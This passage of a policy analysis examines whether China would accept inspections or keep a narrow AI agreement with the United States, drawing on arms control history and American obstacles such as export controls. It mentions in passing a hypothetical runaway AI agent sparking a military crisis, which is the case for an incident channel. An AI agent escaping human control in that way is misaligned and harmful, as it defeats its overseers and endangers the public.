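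In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of pressure, China allowed a search in a Saudi port with American experts present, which found none of the chemicals. Chinese officials see the case as a reminder that foreign intelligence can be wrong and that the accused country is embarrassed anyway.

The nuclear test ban treaty gives more mixed evidence. China agreed to host eleven monitoring stations and a laboratory, as part of a worldwide network that detects explosions and samples the air. But it wanted on-site inspections to be difficult to start, and opposed basing them on other countries' spying. Under the compromise, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an inspection. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty isn't in force, so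 nobody can request an inspection yet.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. China doesn't have to accept them because it is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. It has nevertheless offered some civilian sites for inspection since 1989, and in 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol that gives the IAEA more information. China chooses which sites to list and leaves out military ones. It also stopped filing voluntary annual reports on its civilian plutonium after 2017, when outsiders were becoming more interested in its nuclear build-up.

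China seems most willing to accept inspectors when an international organization sends them, the rules also apply to other members, and the inspectors can't see its military sites. Sovereignty doesn't prevent inspections in these cases, because China has consented to the rules and can leave the treaty. By contrast, China's draft treaty on space weapons leaves verification to a later protocol, and China has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

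On this evidence, China might one day let an international body visit declared civilian data centres, count the chips and check the records of large training runs. But AI is harder to inspect than chemicals. An inspector can confirm that a factory isn't making nerve gas without learning much about its commercial products, whereas the most valuable thing in a data centre is a file that a spy could copy. The same data centre may also serve both a bank and the army, so it is hard to separate civilian sites from military ones. AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA to send inspectors. WAICO's founding agreement gives it no such power, and the United States isn't a member.

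### Would China keep a deal?

People who expect a narrow agreement argue that China and the United States can cooperate where their interests overlap, even if they distrust each other. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon or a runaway AI agent to start a military crisis. A narrow deal doesn't require either side to stop competing on AI. Bessent, who promotes the talks, also says that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

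Sceptics reply that China has broken narrow promises before. American officials say it violated the 2015 commitment not to steal trade secrets online. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, so it is hard to credit the agreement with the improvement. The United States has also said it can't certify China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it is concerned about research on drugs that could serve as weapons. China denies breaking the convention, and no member has used a challenge inspection to find out.

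Beijing also might not respond to calls on an incident channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. An incident channel would be most useful during a crisis over Taiwan, but China would also be most tempted to close it then.

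This is a good reason not to rely on the channel, but the channel could still be useful. A government that warns of a runaway agent protects itself, because the warning makes retaliation less likely. If China stays silent, the United States is about as well off as it would be without the agreement, as long as it doesn't take silence as proof that nothing is wrong. Cheating on a training limit would be far more serious, because a country that kept to the limit could fall behind one that didn't. So the commitments China is most likely to accept also require the least trust.

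### Obstacles on the American side

Several of the obstacles have little to do with Chinese ideas of sovereignty. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance would rule out a limit on training even if Beijing offered one.

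Export controls are the main Chinese grievance, and the United States has kept them out of the AI talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains (China News Service, 2026). The controls will make it harder for a Chinese official to defend sharing test results with a government that is trying to slow down the companies being tested, even if American officials can argue that chips are a separate matter of national security.

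The American record on inspection is mixed too. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and China has since called for new negotiations on such a protocol. American law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security. Congress would probably want at least as strong a right of refusal before it let inspectors, some of them perhaps Chinese, into data centres that the Pentagon also uses.
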